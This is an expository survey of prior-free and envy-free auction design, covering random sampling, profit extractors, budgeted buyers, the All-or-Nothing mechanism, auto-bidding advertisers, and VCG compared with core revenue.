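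Devanur and colleagues also generalise random sampling. Their auction splits buyers into two groups by flipping a coin for each, and rejects the group without the highest bidder. It uses the rejected group's bids to calculate virtual values, which determine whom it serves in the other group. Its approximation factor for limited supply, positions and matroids is 12.5, the product of 2 for the lotteries, 4/3 for the difference between truthful and envy-free payments, and Alaei and colleagues' 4.68 for uneven groups. This is worse than 3.42, but the auction stays truthful in a matroid even if buyers know their roles.

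### Any setting where the seller can drop a buyer

Outside matroids, the results assume only that the seller can drop any buyer from a group and that roles are random. A variant of the sampling auction has a factor of 189 in this setting. Ha and Hartline reduced this to about 32 with one method and 19 with another, and later to 11. A 2013 auction by Devanur, Ha and Hartline reached 7.5, and the decomposition paper reached 6.51.

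The auction with factor 6.51 combines sampling with a profit extractor, which generalizes the auction that raises a fixed amount C. The seller gives the extractor a target list of values. If each actual value is at least the target of the same rank, the extractor earns at least the EFO of the target list, and otherwise it sells nothing.

1. With probability 31%, run a second-price auction for a single buyer and stop.
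2. Otherwise, put the two highest bidders in the market, and put each other bidder in the sample with probability 0.29 and in the market with probability 0.71.
3. Run the extractor on the market, with the sample's bids as the target list.

The factor of 6.51 is the sum of the mixture's factors on two parts of the benchmark. EFO of a whole list is never more than the sum of EFO for two parts of it, so the benchmark is at most the sum of one part for the top two buyers and another for everyone else. The second-price auction earns at least half of the first part, a factor of 2. For the second part, the sample's EFO is on average at least 29% of everyone else's EFO. The extractor fails only if, at some point down the list of bids, the sample has had more bidders than the market. The market starts two ahead and its lead grows on average, so the chance of this is at most (0.29/0.71)³, or about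 7%. Subtracting this from 29% shows that the extractor earns at least about 22% of the second part, a factor of 4.51. Mixing the two auctions adds their factors, which gives 2 + 4.51 = 6.51.

Lu, Wan and Zhang (2023), in *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions*, still list 3.42 and 6.5 as the best known factors for their settings.

| Setting | Best known factor | No auction can beat |
|---|---|---|
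| Unlimited copies | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Unlimited copies, with buyers who arrive in random order and must get an answer at once | 4.12 | 4 |
| Limited supply, ad positions, matroids | 3.42 | 2.42 |
| Any setting with random roles where the seller can drop a buyer | 6.51 | 2.42 |

### Buyers with budgets

When buyers have fixed budgets, the envy-free benchmark is useful for welfare as well as revenue. VCG maximizes welfare without budgets, but it may charge a buyer more than they can pay. Suppose two buyers value an item at 10 and 2, and neither can pay more than 1. If the first buyer gets the item for 1, the second would rather swap places. In the best envy-free outcome, the first buyer pays 1 for a ¾ chance of getting the item, and the second gets it the other ¼ of the time for free. The second buyer's expected gain is then ½ whether or not they swap. Expected welfare is 8, compared with 10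 if the first buyer always got the item.

*Prior-free Auctions for Budgeted Agents* (Devanur, Ha and Hartline, 2012) compares auctions with the best envy-free outcome in which no buyer pays more than the budget. For welfare, it uses the clinching auction, in which the price rises and each buyer may claim, at the current price, whatever supply would be left if that buyer chose last. This auction achieves at least half of the benchmark for identical units, ad positions and matroids. For revenue, combining sampling with a profit extractor gives a factor of 10 in any symmetric setting where the seller can drop a buyer. The same approach gave the factor of 7.5 mentioned above for buyers without budgets.

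All buyers must have the same budget. If one buyer has 1 to spend and another has 100, they aren't interchangeable, and forbidding envy between them is as hard to justify as it was for the companies and students buying software.

### Buyers who value items differently

In all these auctions a buyer has one value for being served. When buyers value different items differently, the natural benchmark is the highest revenue from envy-free item prices, but this may be hard to compute even for a seller who knows all the values. It is easy if each buyer's values add up across items, because the seller can price every item at the highest value anyone has for it. Guruswami and colleagues proved that the problem is APX-hard both for unit-demand buyers and for single-minded buyers, who want one particular bundle or nothing. Chen and Deng proved in 2010 that the unit-demand problem is NP-hard even if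 the seller has only one unit of each item. *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts* (2026) uses their result to show that finding the most profitable fair contracts is also NP-hard.

Guruswami and colleagues give algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of the best revenue for both kinds of buyer, and a truthful mechanism that also has a logarithmic factor. With unit demand and unlimited copies, a logarithm can arise from charging the same price for every item. Each buyer then takes their favourite if it is worth the price, so the revenue depends only on the price and each buyer's highest value. Goldberg and colleagues show that the best single price for n such values earns at least their total divided by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, which is roughly the natural logarithm of n. The worst case is a list like 100, 50, 33⅓, 25 and so on. For 100 buyers these values add up to about 519, but no single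 price earns more than 100. Random sampling makes this scheme truthful and loses at most another factor of 4.68, unless most of the money would come from a single buyer.

It is less clear whether a fast algorithm could do much better than a logarithmic approximation. *Logarithmic Approximation for Road Pricing on Grids* (2025), which treats road tolls as envy-free prices with road segments as goods and drivers as buyers, cites a 2008 proof that none can for the general problem. But the proof assumes that it is computationally hard to find large, equal-sized groups on the two sides of a network with no links between them.

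Another result, proved by Chalermsook, Laekhanukar and Nanongkai in 2013, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. They showed that if each buyer is interested in up to k items, and k is not too large, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best revenue. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof. The 2013 argument therefore no longer supports this limit. The APX-hardness and NP-hardness results need only the assumption that P differs from NP, which remains open.

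### What a worst-case factor tells a seller

A factor of 2.42 guarantees about 41% of the benchmark even if someone who knew the auction's rules had chosen the buyers' values to make it perform badly. Few sellers face such buyers, and Devanur and colleagues say that their factors are too large to matter in practice by themselves and that the auctions usually do much better than these guarantees. For example, if all values lie within a fixed range, the revenue of random sampling approaches that of the best single price as the number of buyers grows.

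A seller who compares auctions by their factors can choose the wrong one. The cost-sharing auction has factor 4, and random sampling has a proven factor of 4.68. But the cost-sharing auction usually gets money from only one of its two groups, so it loses about half of the revenue in a large market, where random sampling loses almost nothing. The auction with factor 6.51 sells to one buyer at the second-highest bid with probability 31%, even if thousands of others are willing to pay. This protects the seller when two buyers have nearly all the money, but it wastes revenue on most other lists of bids.

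The guarantee against known distributions is also modest. By the argument in the previous section, an auction with factor 2.42 earns at least 1/7.3 of the best average revenue for any tail-regular distribution. A seller who roughly knows the distribution could earn far more by setting a price.

Worst-case analysis is more useful for ruling out designs. The auction that charges each buyer the price that would earn the most from the other bids looks excellent when values come from a bounded distribution. Only worst-case analysis shows that it fails when two prices earn almost the same revenue. Devanur and colleagues reject reserve-price auctions for general matroids on the same grounds.

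A seller who has a forecast of each buyer's value can also fall back on a worst-case auction when the forecasts are wrong. For digital goods, the main auction of Lu and colleagues offers each buyer a price equal to their forecast value if every other buyer's bid matches its forecast. Otherwise, it sets the buyer's price as a worst-case auction with factor 2.42 would. The auction is truthful because a buyer's own bid doesn't affect which rule applies to them. If all the forecasts are right, everyone pays full value. If two or more are wrong, the worst-case auction's rule sets every price.

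When exactly one forecast is wrong, the buyer it concerns gets the forecast price while the others go through the ordinary auction, and the two rules together may earn little. Lu and colleagues therefore sometimes offer every buyer their forecast price regardless of the bids. With one wrong forecast, this still earns at least half of the benchmark, because the benchmark sells at least two copies and only one sale can fail. The combined auction earns the buyers' total value when the forecasts are right and has a factor of 4.42 when they are wrong. Lu and colleagues also prove that any truthful auction that collects the total value under perfect forecasts must have a factor of at least 3 otherwise, so this use of forecasts always weakens the 2.42 guarantee.

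## Can one auction be truthful and charge everyone the same envy-free price?

The auctions that come close to the envy-free benchmark are not envy-free. Random sampling can sell a film for 5 to a buyer who values it at 12 and turn away a buyer who values it at 9, because it randomly puts them in different groups. Goldberg and Hartline (2003) point out in *Envy-Free Auctions for Digital Goods* that such auctions are impractical where customers object to paying different prices. They ask whether a truthful auction can always use a single price, so that everyone who values a copy above it buys and everyone who values it below goes without. Both senses of envy-freeness require this single-price rule when copies are identical and there are no lotteries over who wins.

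A truthful auction can charge everyone the same envy-free price, as VCG does when the number of copies k is fixed. Goldberg and Hartline pick k at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which comes within a factor of about 2 log₂ n of the benchmark for n buyers, or about 20 for a thousand. They also prove that the factor for any truthful single-price auction must grow at least in proportion to log n / log log n, so none can do much better.

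The proof uses the fact that if a truthful auction always charges everyone the same price, the chance that this price is at most x can't depend on any bid above x. Otherwise a buyer could change their own chance of paying x or less by switching from one bid above x to another.

An auction with a factor of 5 must earn at least a fifth of what the best single price earns. If 900 buyers bid 1 and 100 bid very slightly more, the best single price earns about 1,000, so the auction must earn about 200. A price above 1 earns only about 100, so the auction must charge 1 or less with probability at least 1/9. By the restriction, this probability stays the same if the 100 bid a million instead, when a price of 1 earns next to nothing by comparison. Now suppose 90 of those 100 bid a million and the other ten bid very slightly more. By the same calculation, the auction must charge more than 1 and at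 most a million with probability at least 1/9. Each further group, a tenth of the size and bidding far more, adds at least another 1/9. With enough buyers for ten groups, the probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

### Rounding the revenue

Goldberg and Hartline avoid this limit by letting one of the two properties fail occasionally. They start from the cost-sharing rule of the previous section, which splits a target R equally among as many of the highest bidders as will pay their share. For a fixed R, this rule is truthful and charges every winner the same price. The seller wants R to be close to the best single-price revenue, but that revenue depends on the bids.

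Suppose 100 buyers value a download at 10 and five value it at 6. The best single price earns 1,000. Removing one of the 100 lowers that revenue to 990, while removing one of the five leaves it at 1,000. The first auction uses random rounding to turn these slightly different revenues into the same target.

1. The seller draws a random grid of amounts, each twice the one before, such as 350, 700 and 1,400.
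2. For each buyer, the seller calculates the best single-price revenue from the other bids and rounds it down to the grid.
3. The seller uses the result as that buyer's target in the cost-sharing rule.

With this grid, every buyer's target is 700. Splitting it among all 105 buyers would mean charging each 6.67, which five of them won't pay, so the other 100 pay 7 each. The auction is always truthful because a buyer's bid doesn't affect their own target.

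The auction has a single price unless a grid point falls between 990 and 1,000, which happens with probability log₂(1,000/990), or 1.4%. If the grid contains 497.5 and 995, for example, the 100 high buyers have a target of 497.5 and pay 4.74 each. The other five have a target of 995 and refuse their price of 9.85. They would have paid 4.74, so they envy the winners.

The second auction rounds the best revenue from all the bids and uses that one target for everyone, so it always has a single price, but a buyer can now affect the target. If the grid contains 995, honest bids lead to a price of 9.95. If one high buyer then bids 9.9 instead of 10, the best revenue falls to 990, the target falls to 497.5 and the price falls to 4.74. If the grid has no point between 990 and 1,000, no buyer can lower the target. A buyer can raise it, but that only increases the price.

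Goldberg and Hartline call this auction truthful with high probability, because the chance that anyone could gain by lying approaches zero as the number of sales grows. This is much weaker than truthfulness. In the example, a buyer who bids 9.9 always gets the download, because the price then can't exceed 9.9, and the bid halves the price 1.4% of the time. So a buyer who knew the other bids would bid below their true value. Goldberg and Hartline concede this, and rely on buyers not knowing enough about one another to do it.

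A finer grid loses less revenue to rounding but makes a split more likely. With 100 sales, as in the example, their formulas give the following.

| | Each grid point is 2 times the last | Each grid point is 1.1 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a grid point between 990 and 1,000 | 1.4% | 10.5% |
| Share of the best revenue, always truthful auction | At least 71% | At least 85% |
| Share of the best revenue, always envy-free auction | 72% | 95% |

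The seller can use a finer grid as the market grows. If each grid point is 1 + 1/√m times the previous one, where m is the number of sales at the best price, the revenue share approaches 100% and the chance of a split still approaches zero.

### Buyers with budgets

Selling several units to each buyer creates a different conflict, which randomization hasn't resolved. *Walrasian Pricing in Multi-unit Auctions* (Brânzei, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2016) studies a seller with m identical units. Buyer i values every unit at vᵢ and can't spend more than a budget Bᵢ. The seller knows the budgets but not the values. Brânzei and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that budgets are easier to verify than preferences.

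With budgets, clearing prices may not exist. Suppose there are three units and two buyers, who each value a unit at 1.1 and have a budget of 1. At any price above 0.5, neither can afford a second unit, so at most two units sell. At 0.5 or less, each wants at least two, which makes four. (Without budgets, a price of 1.1 would clear the market.)

Envy-free prices still exist. If a price is envy-free, so is every higher price, because demand only falls as the price rises. So if prices come in small steps, one of them is the lowest envy-free price. In the example, with steps of 0.01, it is 0.51.

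### Why some units must stay unsold

Now suppose each buyer values a unit at 3 and has a budget of 6, and there are again three units. Below a price of 3, each buyer wants at least two, so 3 is the lowest envy-free price. At that price both buyers are indifferent, and the seller can sell two units to one buyer and one to the other. Suppose buyer 2 gets the single unit.

If buyer 2 claims a value of 2.5, the lowest envy-free price drops to 2.5. Buyer 1 then wants two units, which still leaves one for buyer 2, who now gains 0.5 instead of nothing.

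Brânzei and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can always produce Pareto-efficient outcomes with envy-free prices. An outcome is Pareto-efficient here if no other envy-free price and allocation would make a buyer or the seller better off without making anyone worse off.

1. With values of 3 and 3, a price below 3 isn't envy-free, and a price above 3 sells nothing. The only efficient outcome is to sell all three units at 3, so one buyer, say buyer 2, gets a single unit and gains nothing.
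2. With values of 3 and 2.5, a price below 2.5 isn't envy-free. At 2.5, buyer 1 takes two units and gains 1, and efficiency requires the seller to sell the third unit to buyer 2, for a revenue of 7.5. At any higher price, buyer 1 gains less than 1, buyer 2 buys nothing and the seller earns at most 6.
3. In the first case, buyer 2 can therefore gain by claiming a value of 2.5.

The same conflict can arise without requiring efficiency. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a truthful auction with envy-free prices must sometimes leave units unsold that somebody would buy at its price, unless it sometimes sets a price above the values of all buyers who could afford a unit at the lowest envy-free price.

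### The All-or-Nothing mechanism

Their All-or-Nothing mechanism withholds units only from buyers who are indifferent at the price.

1. The seller finds the lowest envy-free price for the reported values.
2. Buyers whose value is above the price get as many units as they can afford.
3. The seller goes through the buyers whose value equals the price in a fixed order. Each gets all the units they can afford if enough are left, and otherwise none.

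When both buyers have a value of 3, one gets two units and the other gets none, so the third unit stays unsold. If the second buyer claims a value of 2.5, they still get none, because they could afford two units and only one is left.

To see why the mechanism is truthful, suppose a buyer lies and gets some units at a price p′ below their true value. The mechanism must have given them as many units as they can afford at p′, which is also their true demand at that price. So p′ would still be envy-free if they reported honestly. The mechanism charges the lowest envy-free price, so by reporting honestly the buyer would pay at most p′ per unit and get at least as many units. This argument would fail if a buyer could get only some of the units they can afford, which is why the third step is all or nothing.

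The argument also works only if the seller knows the budgets. Suppose three units are for sale and two buyers each value a unit at 10 and have a budget of 6. The price has to be just above 3, where each buyer can afford one unit. If buyer 1 could claim a budget of 3, a price just above 2 would be envy-free, with one unit for buyer 1 and two for buyer 2. Buyer 1 would get the same unit for about 1 less.

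### How much the mechanism loses

The guarantees depend on how dominant the largest buyer is, as measured by the market share s. This is the largest fraction of the units sold that any one buyer could get when as many units as possible are sold at the lowest envy-free price. When both buyers have a value of 3, one of them could get two of the three units, so s is 2/3.

Brânzei and colleagues prove that All-or-Nothing achieves at least 1 − s of the highest welfare under envy-free prices. The lowest envy-free price gives the best welfare because more units sell there. All-or-Nothing uses the same price and falls short only when an indifferent buyer wanted more units than were left. That buyer could have taken all the leftover units, so those units make up at most a share s of the sales. Everyone who buys values a unit at least as much as this buyer does, so the share of welfare lost is also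 at most s.

All-or-Nothing's revenue is within a factor of max(2, 1/(1 − s)) of the revenue at the best envy-free price. If the best price is the lowest envy-free price, the previous argument applies. If it is higher, everyone who buys at the best price also buys at the lowest one, and spends more than half their budget there, since what remains is less than the price of one more unit. Revenue at the best price can't exceed those buyers' total budgets, so All-or-Nothing earns at least half as much.

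The first example comes close to this limit. The mechanism charges 0.51 and earns 1.02, while a price of 1 would also sell two units and earn 2. More competition doesn't help here. With 100 such buyers and 199 units, the market share is only 1%, but the mechanism still charges 0.51 and earns 51 instead of 100. Welfare is still the highest that envy-free prices allow.

No other truthful auction with envy-free prices can guarantee much more. Suppose there are 12 units and two buyers, each with a budget of 8, who value a unit at 1.12 and 1.11. Each can afford seven units at a price of 1.11 or 1.12, so at any price below 1.11 they demand at least 14 units in total. At 1.11, the seller could sell seven units to buyer 1 and five to buyer 2.

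But a truthful auction can't sell buyer 2 any units. If it did, buyer 2 would have a reason to lie when their value was 1.115. The price would then have to be at least 1.115, so they would gain nothing by being honest, but by claiming a value of 1.11 they could get a unit for 0.005 less than it is worth to them. So only buyer 1 buys, and seven of the 12 units sell. As the two values get closer, the factor by which both welfare and revenue fall short approaches 12/7, or about 1.71. With m units, the same construction gives a factor of 2 − 4/(m + 2), which approaches 2 as m grows.

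In that construction, buyer 1's market share is slightly above one half and falls towards one half as m grows. Brânzei and colleagues conclude that All-or-Nothing is the best possible mechanism when no market share exceeds one half.

If buyers with higher values never have smaller budgets, the mechanism achieves half of the best welfare whatever the market share. It also earns half of the best revenue unless the market is a monopsony, where one buyer could afford every unit at the second-highest value. In a monopsony, no truthful auction with envy-free prices can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue. For example, if one buyer values a unit at 100 and the others value it at 1, charging that buyer 50 would give them a reason to claim a value just above 1. EFO⁽²⁾ excludes the highest value because of the same problem.

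### Giving up the single price, or honest bids

A seller who can charge buyers different amounts doesn't have to waste units. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) reports a theorem of Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan that, with known budgets, the clinching auction is the only truthful, Pareto-efficient auction. Suppose three units are for sale to two buyers, who each value a unit at 3 and have a budget of 6. In the clinching auction, the price rises from zero. Just above 2, each buyer can afford only two units, so each gets the one unit the other can't afford, at a price of 2. They compete for the last unit until its price reaches 3, and one of them gets it.

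One buyer pays 5 for two units and the other pays 2 for one. Both gain 1 and neither would swap places, but no single price per unit produces this outcome, since at 2 both buyers would want three units. Revenue is 7, compared with 6 under All-or-Nothing. The buyer with one unit would still pay 2 for it after claiming a value of 2.5, so the lie that showed the single-price auction was not truthful has no effect here.

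The clinching auction also requires known budgets. According to *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010), Dobzinski and his co-authors proved that no deterministic truthful auction is Pareto-optimal when both values and budgets are private. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) constructs a randomized auction that works with private budgets.

Alternatively, the seller can keep the single price and accept strategic bids. If the seller always charges the lowest envy-free price and sells as many units as possible, the buyer who would get one unit at a price of 3 will lower their bid to 2.01, but no further, because at 2 or less the other buyer would take all three units. All three units then sell at 2.01, and neither buyer can gain by changing their bid. Revenue is 6.03, about the same as under All-or-Nothing, and welfare is 9 instead of 6.

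*Walrasian Dynamics in Multi-unit Markets* (Brânzei and Filos-Ratsikas, 2017) shows that this outcome holds more generally. Buyers start from honest bids and take turns choosing their best bid given everyone else's. Whatever envy-free pricing rule the seller uses, the bids eventually stop changing, every buyer ends up at least as well off as under honest bidding, and welfare is below the best possible by at most the largest budget. If buyers start from dishonest bids, the bids may cycle forever. Even All-or-Nothing has equilibria in which buyers don't bid honestly. It still earns about a quarter of the best revenue in all of these equilibria if nobody bids above their value and each buyer's budget is small compared with the whole market.

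### Buyers who don't care about leftover money

Buyers gain from lowering a price because they keep the money they save. But many online advertisers now give bidding software a budget and a target return. The software buys as much value as it can within those limits, and unspent money does not count toward its objective.

Liu, Shen and Wang (2026), in *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers under Budget and RoS Constraints*, prove that charging market-clearing prices is truthful for value maximizers with budgets and return-on-spend (RoS) targets. An advertiser's RoS is the total value they get divided by what they pay. The information assumptions are the reverse of those for All-or-Nothing. The platform knows every advertiser's values, which it predicts from past data, while budgets and return targets are private.

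The prices come from one multiplier per advertiser. Each ad slot goes to the advertiser with the highest product of multiplier and value, and its price is that product. An advertiser with a target return of τ has a multiplier of at most 1/τ, or lower if the budget would otherwise run out. Suppose two advertisers each have a budget of 100 and a target return of 1.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
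| Advertiser 1's value | 100 | 1,000 |
| Advertiser 2's value | 0 | 90 |
| Clearing price | 9.09 | 90.91 |

Advertiser 1's multiplier is 1/11, and they get both slots for exactly 100. Advertiser 2's multiplier is 1, so they would pay at most 90 for slot B. If advertiser 1 claimed a budget of only 95, the prices would fall to 9 for slot A and 90 for slot B, and advertiser 2 would get about 4% of slot B. The platform can divide a slot because it stands for many ad views. Advertiser 1 would lose the value of that share and save 5, but they place no value on saved money.

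The general proof has two parts. An advertiser who understates their budget or asks for a higher return lowers their own multiplier, so no price rises and every other advertiser gets at least as much value as before. Because the clearing outcome is Pareto-efficient, the advertiser who lied can't also gain. An advertiser who overstates their budget or accepts a lower return either leaves the outcome unchanged or breaks their true limits.

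Liu and colleagues compare the revenue from clearing prices with the most a seller could collect within the advertisers' limits, using any allocation and payments. In the example, a seller who could ignore incentives would sell slot A to advertiser 1 for 100 and slot B to advertiser 2 for 90, earning 190 instead of 100. Clearing prices always earn at least half of that maximum. Advertisers who run out of budget pay all they can, so any extra revenue must come from selling their slots to advertisers limited by their return targets. Those advertisers can't pay more for the slots than the clearing prices, so the extra is at most what the advertisers who run out of budget already pay.

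The example violates the theorem's assumption that no advertiser can afford everything. Adding a cheap third slot that only advertiser 2 wants would fix this and hardly change the numbers.

These prices clear the market in a weaker sense than usual. Suppose two advertisers with large budgets value a slot at 12 and have a target return of 1.2. At a price of 10, both want the whole slot, and at any higher price neither does. Liu and colleagues let the platform give each advertiser half and count only that half as the advertiser's demand, although each still wants the rest at that price. So when there are ties, the prices are not envy-free in the sense of giving every buyer a favourite bundle.

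The result also depends on each advertiser having a single multiplier for all slots. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that a first-price auction is truthful for such advertisers if their software must bid the same multiple of value everywhere, but not if it can vary the multiple from one search to another. In second-price auctions, the same budgets and targets can lead to several equilibria, and honesty may be best in some but not others. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) therefore compares the worst outcome after an honest report with the worst after a lie, and does the same for the best outcomes. By both tests, second-price auctions are truthful for advertisers with a target cost per sale if the software can vary its bids freely. Liu and colleagues don't need such tests, because their clearing prices are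 unique.

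## What replaces these benchmarks when items are worth more together?

A Walrasian equilibrium may not exist when items are complements, meaning that some buyer values a bundle at more than the sum of its parts. Suppose buyer 1 values items A and B at 3 together and at nothing separately, while buyer 2 wants only one item and values either at 2. Giving both items to buyer 1 maximizes welfare, at 3, so by the first welfare theorem any equilibrium must use this allocation. Each item must then cost at least 2, or buyer 2 would want it. But then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than buyer 1 will pay, so no equilibrium exists.

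Envy-free prices still exist, since items may stay unsold, but they can lose almost all the welfare. *Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium* (Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, 2013) gives an example. In a version with ten items, buyer 1 values all ten at 10 and any smaller bundle at nothing, and buyer 2 wants one item and values any of them at 1.1. Buyer 1 will pay at most 10 for all ten, so at least one item would cost 1 or less, and buyer 2 would want it. Envy-free prices therefore cannot sell all ten items to buyer 1, and welfare is at most 1.1 instead of 10.

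VCG doesn't need clearing prices. In the two-item example, it gives both items to buyer 1 for 2, and it stays truthful and efficient whatever the buyers' values are. However, its revenue can be low.

### How VCG can earn nothing from competing buyers

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a sale of two spectrum licences. With the largest value scaled to 1, buyer 1 values the pair at 1 and a single licence at nothing. Buyer 2 wants only licence A and buyer 3 wants only licence B, and each values it at 1. The best allocation serves buyers 2 and 3, for a welfare of 2. The other two buyers get a total value of 1 whether or not buyer 2 takes part, so buyer 2 pays nothing, and neither does buyer 3 by the same reasoning. The seller earns 0, although buyer 1 would have paid up to 1 for the same licences.

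An extra bidder can also lower the seller's revenue, which would rise from 0 to 1 if buyer 3 stayed away. If buyers 2 and 3 valued their licences at only 0.25 each, they ought to lose, but by both bidding 1 they would win and pay nothing. A single buyer who wanted both licences could do the same by bidding under two names. VCG can also discourage useful mergers. Buyers 2 and 3 gain 1 each when they bid separately, but a merged firm would have to pay 1 to beat buyer 1, so they lose by merging unless the merger creates more than 1 in value.

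If buyer 1 instead valued each licence at 0.5, with or without the other, VCG would earn 1. Ausubel and Milgrom conclude that the low revenue rules VCG out for most practical sales.

### The core

Ausubel and Milgrom's test for whether revenue is too low comes from cooperative game theory. For any group S of buyers, let w(S) be the highest total value the seller could create by selling only to that group. An outcome is in the core if the seller's revenue and all the buyers' utilities add up to the highest possible welfare W, and for every group S

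revenue + total utility of the buyers in S ≥ w(S).

If this failed for some group, the seller and that group could drop everyone else and make a deal that was better for all of them. In the licence example, the seller and buyer 1 can create a value of 1 by themselves, so buyers 2 and 3 must together pay at least 1, which is the minimum core revenue. In the example without clearing prices, buyer 1 gets the pair in every core outcome and pays between 2 and 3.

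The core is never empty, because the winners of the best allocation can pay their full values, which gives the seller W, and no group can offer more. Every Walrasian equilibrium is also in the core. Let q be clearing prices, and suppose the seller deals only with group S and gives buyer i the bundle Tᵢ. In the equilibrium, buyer i gets a favourite bundle at prices q, so vᵢ(Tᵢ) is at most i's equilibrium utility plus q(Tᵢ). Summing over the group, w(S) is at most the group's total equilibrium utility plus the price of all the items, which is the seller's revenue.

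The minimum core revenue is thus never above the lowest clearing revenue, and it can be well below it. In the earlier sale of two identical units, clearing prices raised at least 12 and VCG raised 6. The minimum core revenue there is also 6, because the losing buyer would offer the seller no more than that. By this standard, VCG's revenue is competitive in that sale but not in the licence example.

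### Why VCG never earns more than the minimum core revenue

VCG gives buyer i a utility of W − W₋ᵢ, the amount buyer i adds to welfare when everyone else is present. In any core outcome, the seller and the other buyers must together receive at least W₋ᵢ. Since everyone's payoffs add up to W, buyer i receives at most W − W₋ᵢ, which is their VCG utility. This holds for every buyer, and the seller gets whatever the buyers don't, so every core outcome earns the seller at least as much as VCG.

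VCG revenue equals the minimum core revenue exactly when the VCG outcome is in the core. Otherwise, every core outcome gives some buyer strictly less than VCG does, and the seller strictly more.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that the VCG outcome is in the core, whichever buyers take part, exactly when a buyer never adds more value to a group after other buyers have joined it. The condition is sufficient because, if the remaining buyers join the seller and a group S one at a time, each adds at least as much as they would by joining last, which is their VCG utility. The VCG utilities of these remaining buyers therefore add up to at most W − w(S), which leaves at least w(S) for the seller and S.

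The licence example breaks this condition. Buyers 2 and 3 each add 1 when everyone else is present, but together they add only 1 to the value the seller could create with buyer 1 alone. VCG gives each of them 1, so the two buyers receive the total value of 2 and the seller gets nothing.

Gross substitutes buyers always satisfy the condition. Ausubel and Milgrom also prove a converse. If the sellers can't rule out any additive values, a single buyer who violates gross substitutes can put VCG outside the core for some values of the others. For example, suppose buyer 1 still values the pair at 1, one new buyer values A at 0.7, and another values A and B at 0.5 each. The new buyers win A and B respectively, and VCG charges them 0.5 and 0.3. The total is 0.8, but buyer 1 would have paid 1.

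### How the core compares with other revenue benchmarks

Goel, Khani and Paes Leme (2015), in *Core-competitive Auctions*, propose the minimum core revenue as a target for truthful auctions. They compare it with EFO and with a benchmark from Micali and Valiant (2007), the highest welfare possible without the buyer who has the largest value.

| Market | VCG | Minimum core revenue | Micali–Valiant | EFO |
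|---|---|---|---|---|
| One painting, values 10, 6 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Unlimited copies, values 12, 9 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Two ad slots, text ads worth 2 and 2 that need one slot each, an image worth 3 that needs both | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not defined |

The minimum core revenue never exceeds the Micali–Valiant benchmark. If the top buyer pays the VCG price and every other winner pays full value, the outcome is in the core and its revenue equals the maximum welfare without the top buyer, which is the benchmark. In the last row, the top buyer is the image, which loses, so both text ads pay their full value of 2.

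EFO has no clear meaning in the last row because an image can't take the place of a single text ad. The version of EFO with random roles would cover this case, but here everybody knows which ads are images. The core condition rules out a kind of group envy, in which a losing group is willing to pay more than the winners it could replace are paying. It doesn't rule out envy between winners, so it requires no payments when copies are unlimited and nobody competes.

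Goel and colleagues describe the envy-free benchmark as the *minimum* revenue of a pairwise envy-free outcome. This looks like a slip. Hartline, Yan, Devanur and others define it as the maximum, and the minimum would always be zero, since no buyer envies another if the seller sells nothing. Goel and colleagues also say that the benchmark can be arbitrarily higher than core revenue, which is true only of the maximum.

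Micali and Valiant's benchmark is too demanding to tell auctions apart. With unlimited copies, it equals the sum of all buyers' values except the highest, and the best truthful auction misses it by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of buyers. The minimum core revenue is too easy to meet for digital goods, where it is zero, so it can't replace EFO there. It is useful for complements because VCG already reaches it with substitutes, so any shortfall must come from the complements.

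### One image against many text ads

No auction is both truthful and always in the core, so Goel and colleagues look for truthful auctions that earn a good share of the minimum core revenue. They study a common problem in online advertising, where a space on a page can hold either k text ads or one image. The seller knows which ads are images but not what each ad is worth.

VCG raises little revenue when the text ads win. Suppose there are 100 slots, 100 text ads worth 10 each, and an image worth 900 that needs all the slots. The text ads win, but each pays nothing, because the other 99 would still beat the image without it. The minimum core revenue is 900.

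A better rule compares the image's bid with Φ, the most the seller could earn from the text ads at a single price, rather than with the text ads' total value. Here Φ is 1,000, so the text ads win. The seller then uses Goldberg and colleagues' cost-sharing rule to raise 900 from them, so each pays 9. If one ad lowers its bid, Φ falls for the whole group, so no ad can rely on the others to beat the image.

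This rule does poorly when the text ads have very different values. Suppose 100 text ads have the values 100, 50, 33⅓ and so on from the earlier list, where no single price earns more than 100, and the image is worth 600. The image wins and pays 100, but in a core outcome it would pay at least the text ads' total value, about 519.

The paper's deterministic auction therefore multiplies Φ by √(ln k), which is about 2.15 for 100 slots. The image wins if it is worth at least 2.15Φ. Otherwise the text ads win and together pay the image's value divided by 2.15. In the second example the image pays 215 instead of 100, but in the first the text ads pay only 419 instead of 900. The total value of the text ads is at most about ln k times Φ, so the auction loses a factor of roughly √(ln k) whichever side wins.

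Goel and colleagues prove that this is the best possible order of growth for deterministic truthful auctions that meet two conditions. Swapping the bids of two similar ads must swap their outcomes, and a losing ad that lowers its bid must not cause a winner to lose. One example has text ads worth 1, ½, ⅓ and so on down to 1/k, and two images worth √(ln k) each.

1. If an image wins, it pays at most √(ln k). Raising its value to ln k changes neither the winner nor the payment, but the text ads are worth about ln k in total, so the core now asks for about that much.
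2. If text ads win, go down the list from the second ad, raising each ad's value to 1 if it is winning and lowering it to 0 if it is losing. Suppose the last ad raised was number j. It was already winning with a value of 1/j, so it pays at most that. All the winners now have a value of 1 and so pay the same, and there are at most j of them. Revenue is at most 1, while the images keep the core revenue at √(ln k) or more.

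The authors caution that the two conditions are "not completely innocuous", since a deterministic auction that treats identical bids differently can sometimes do better.

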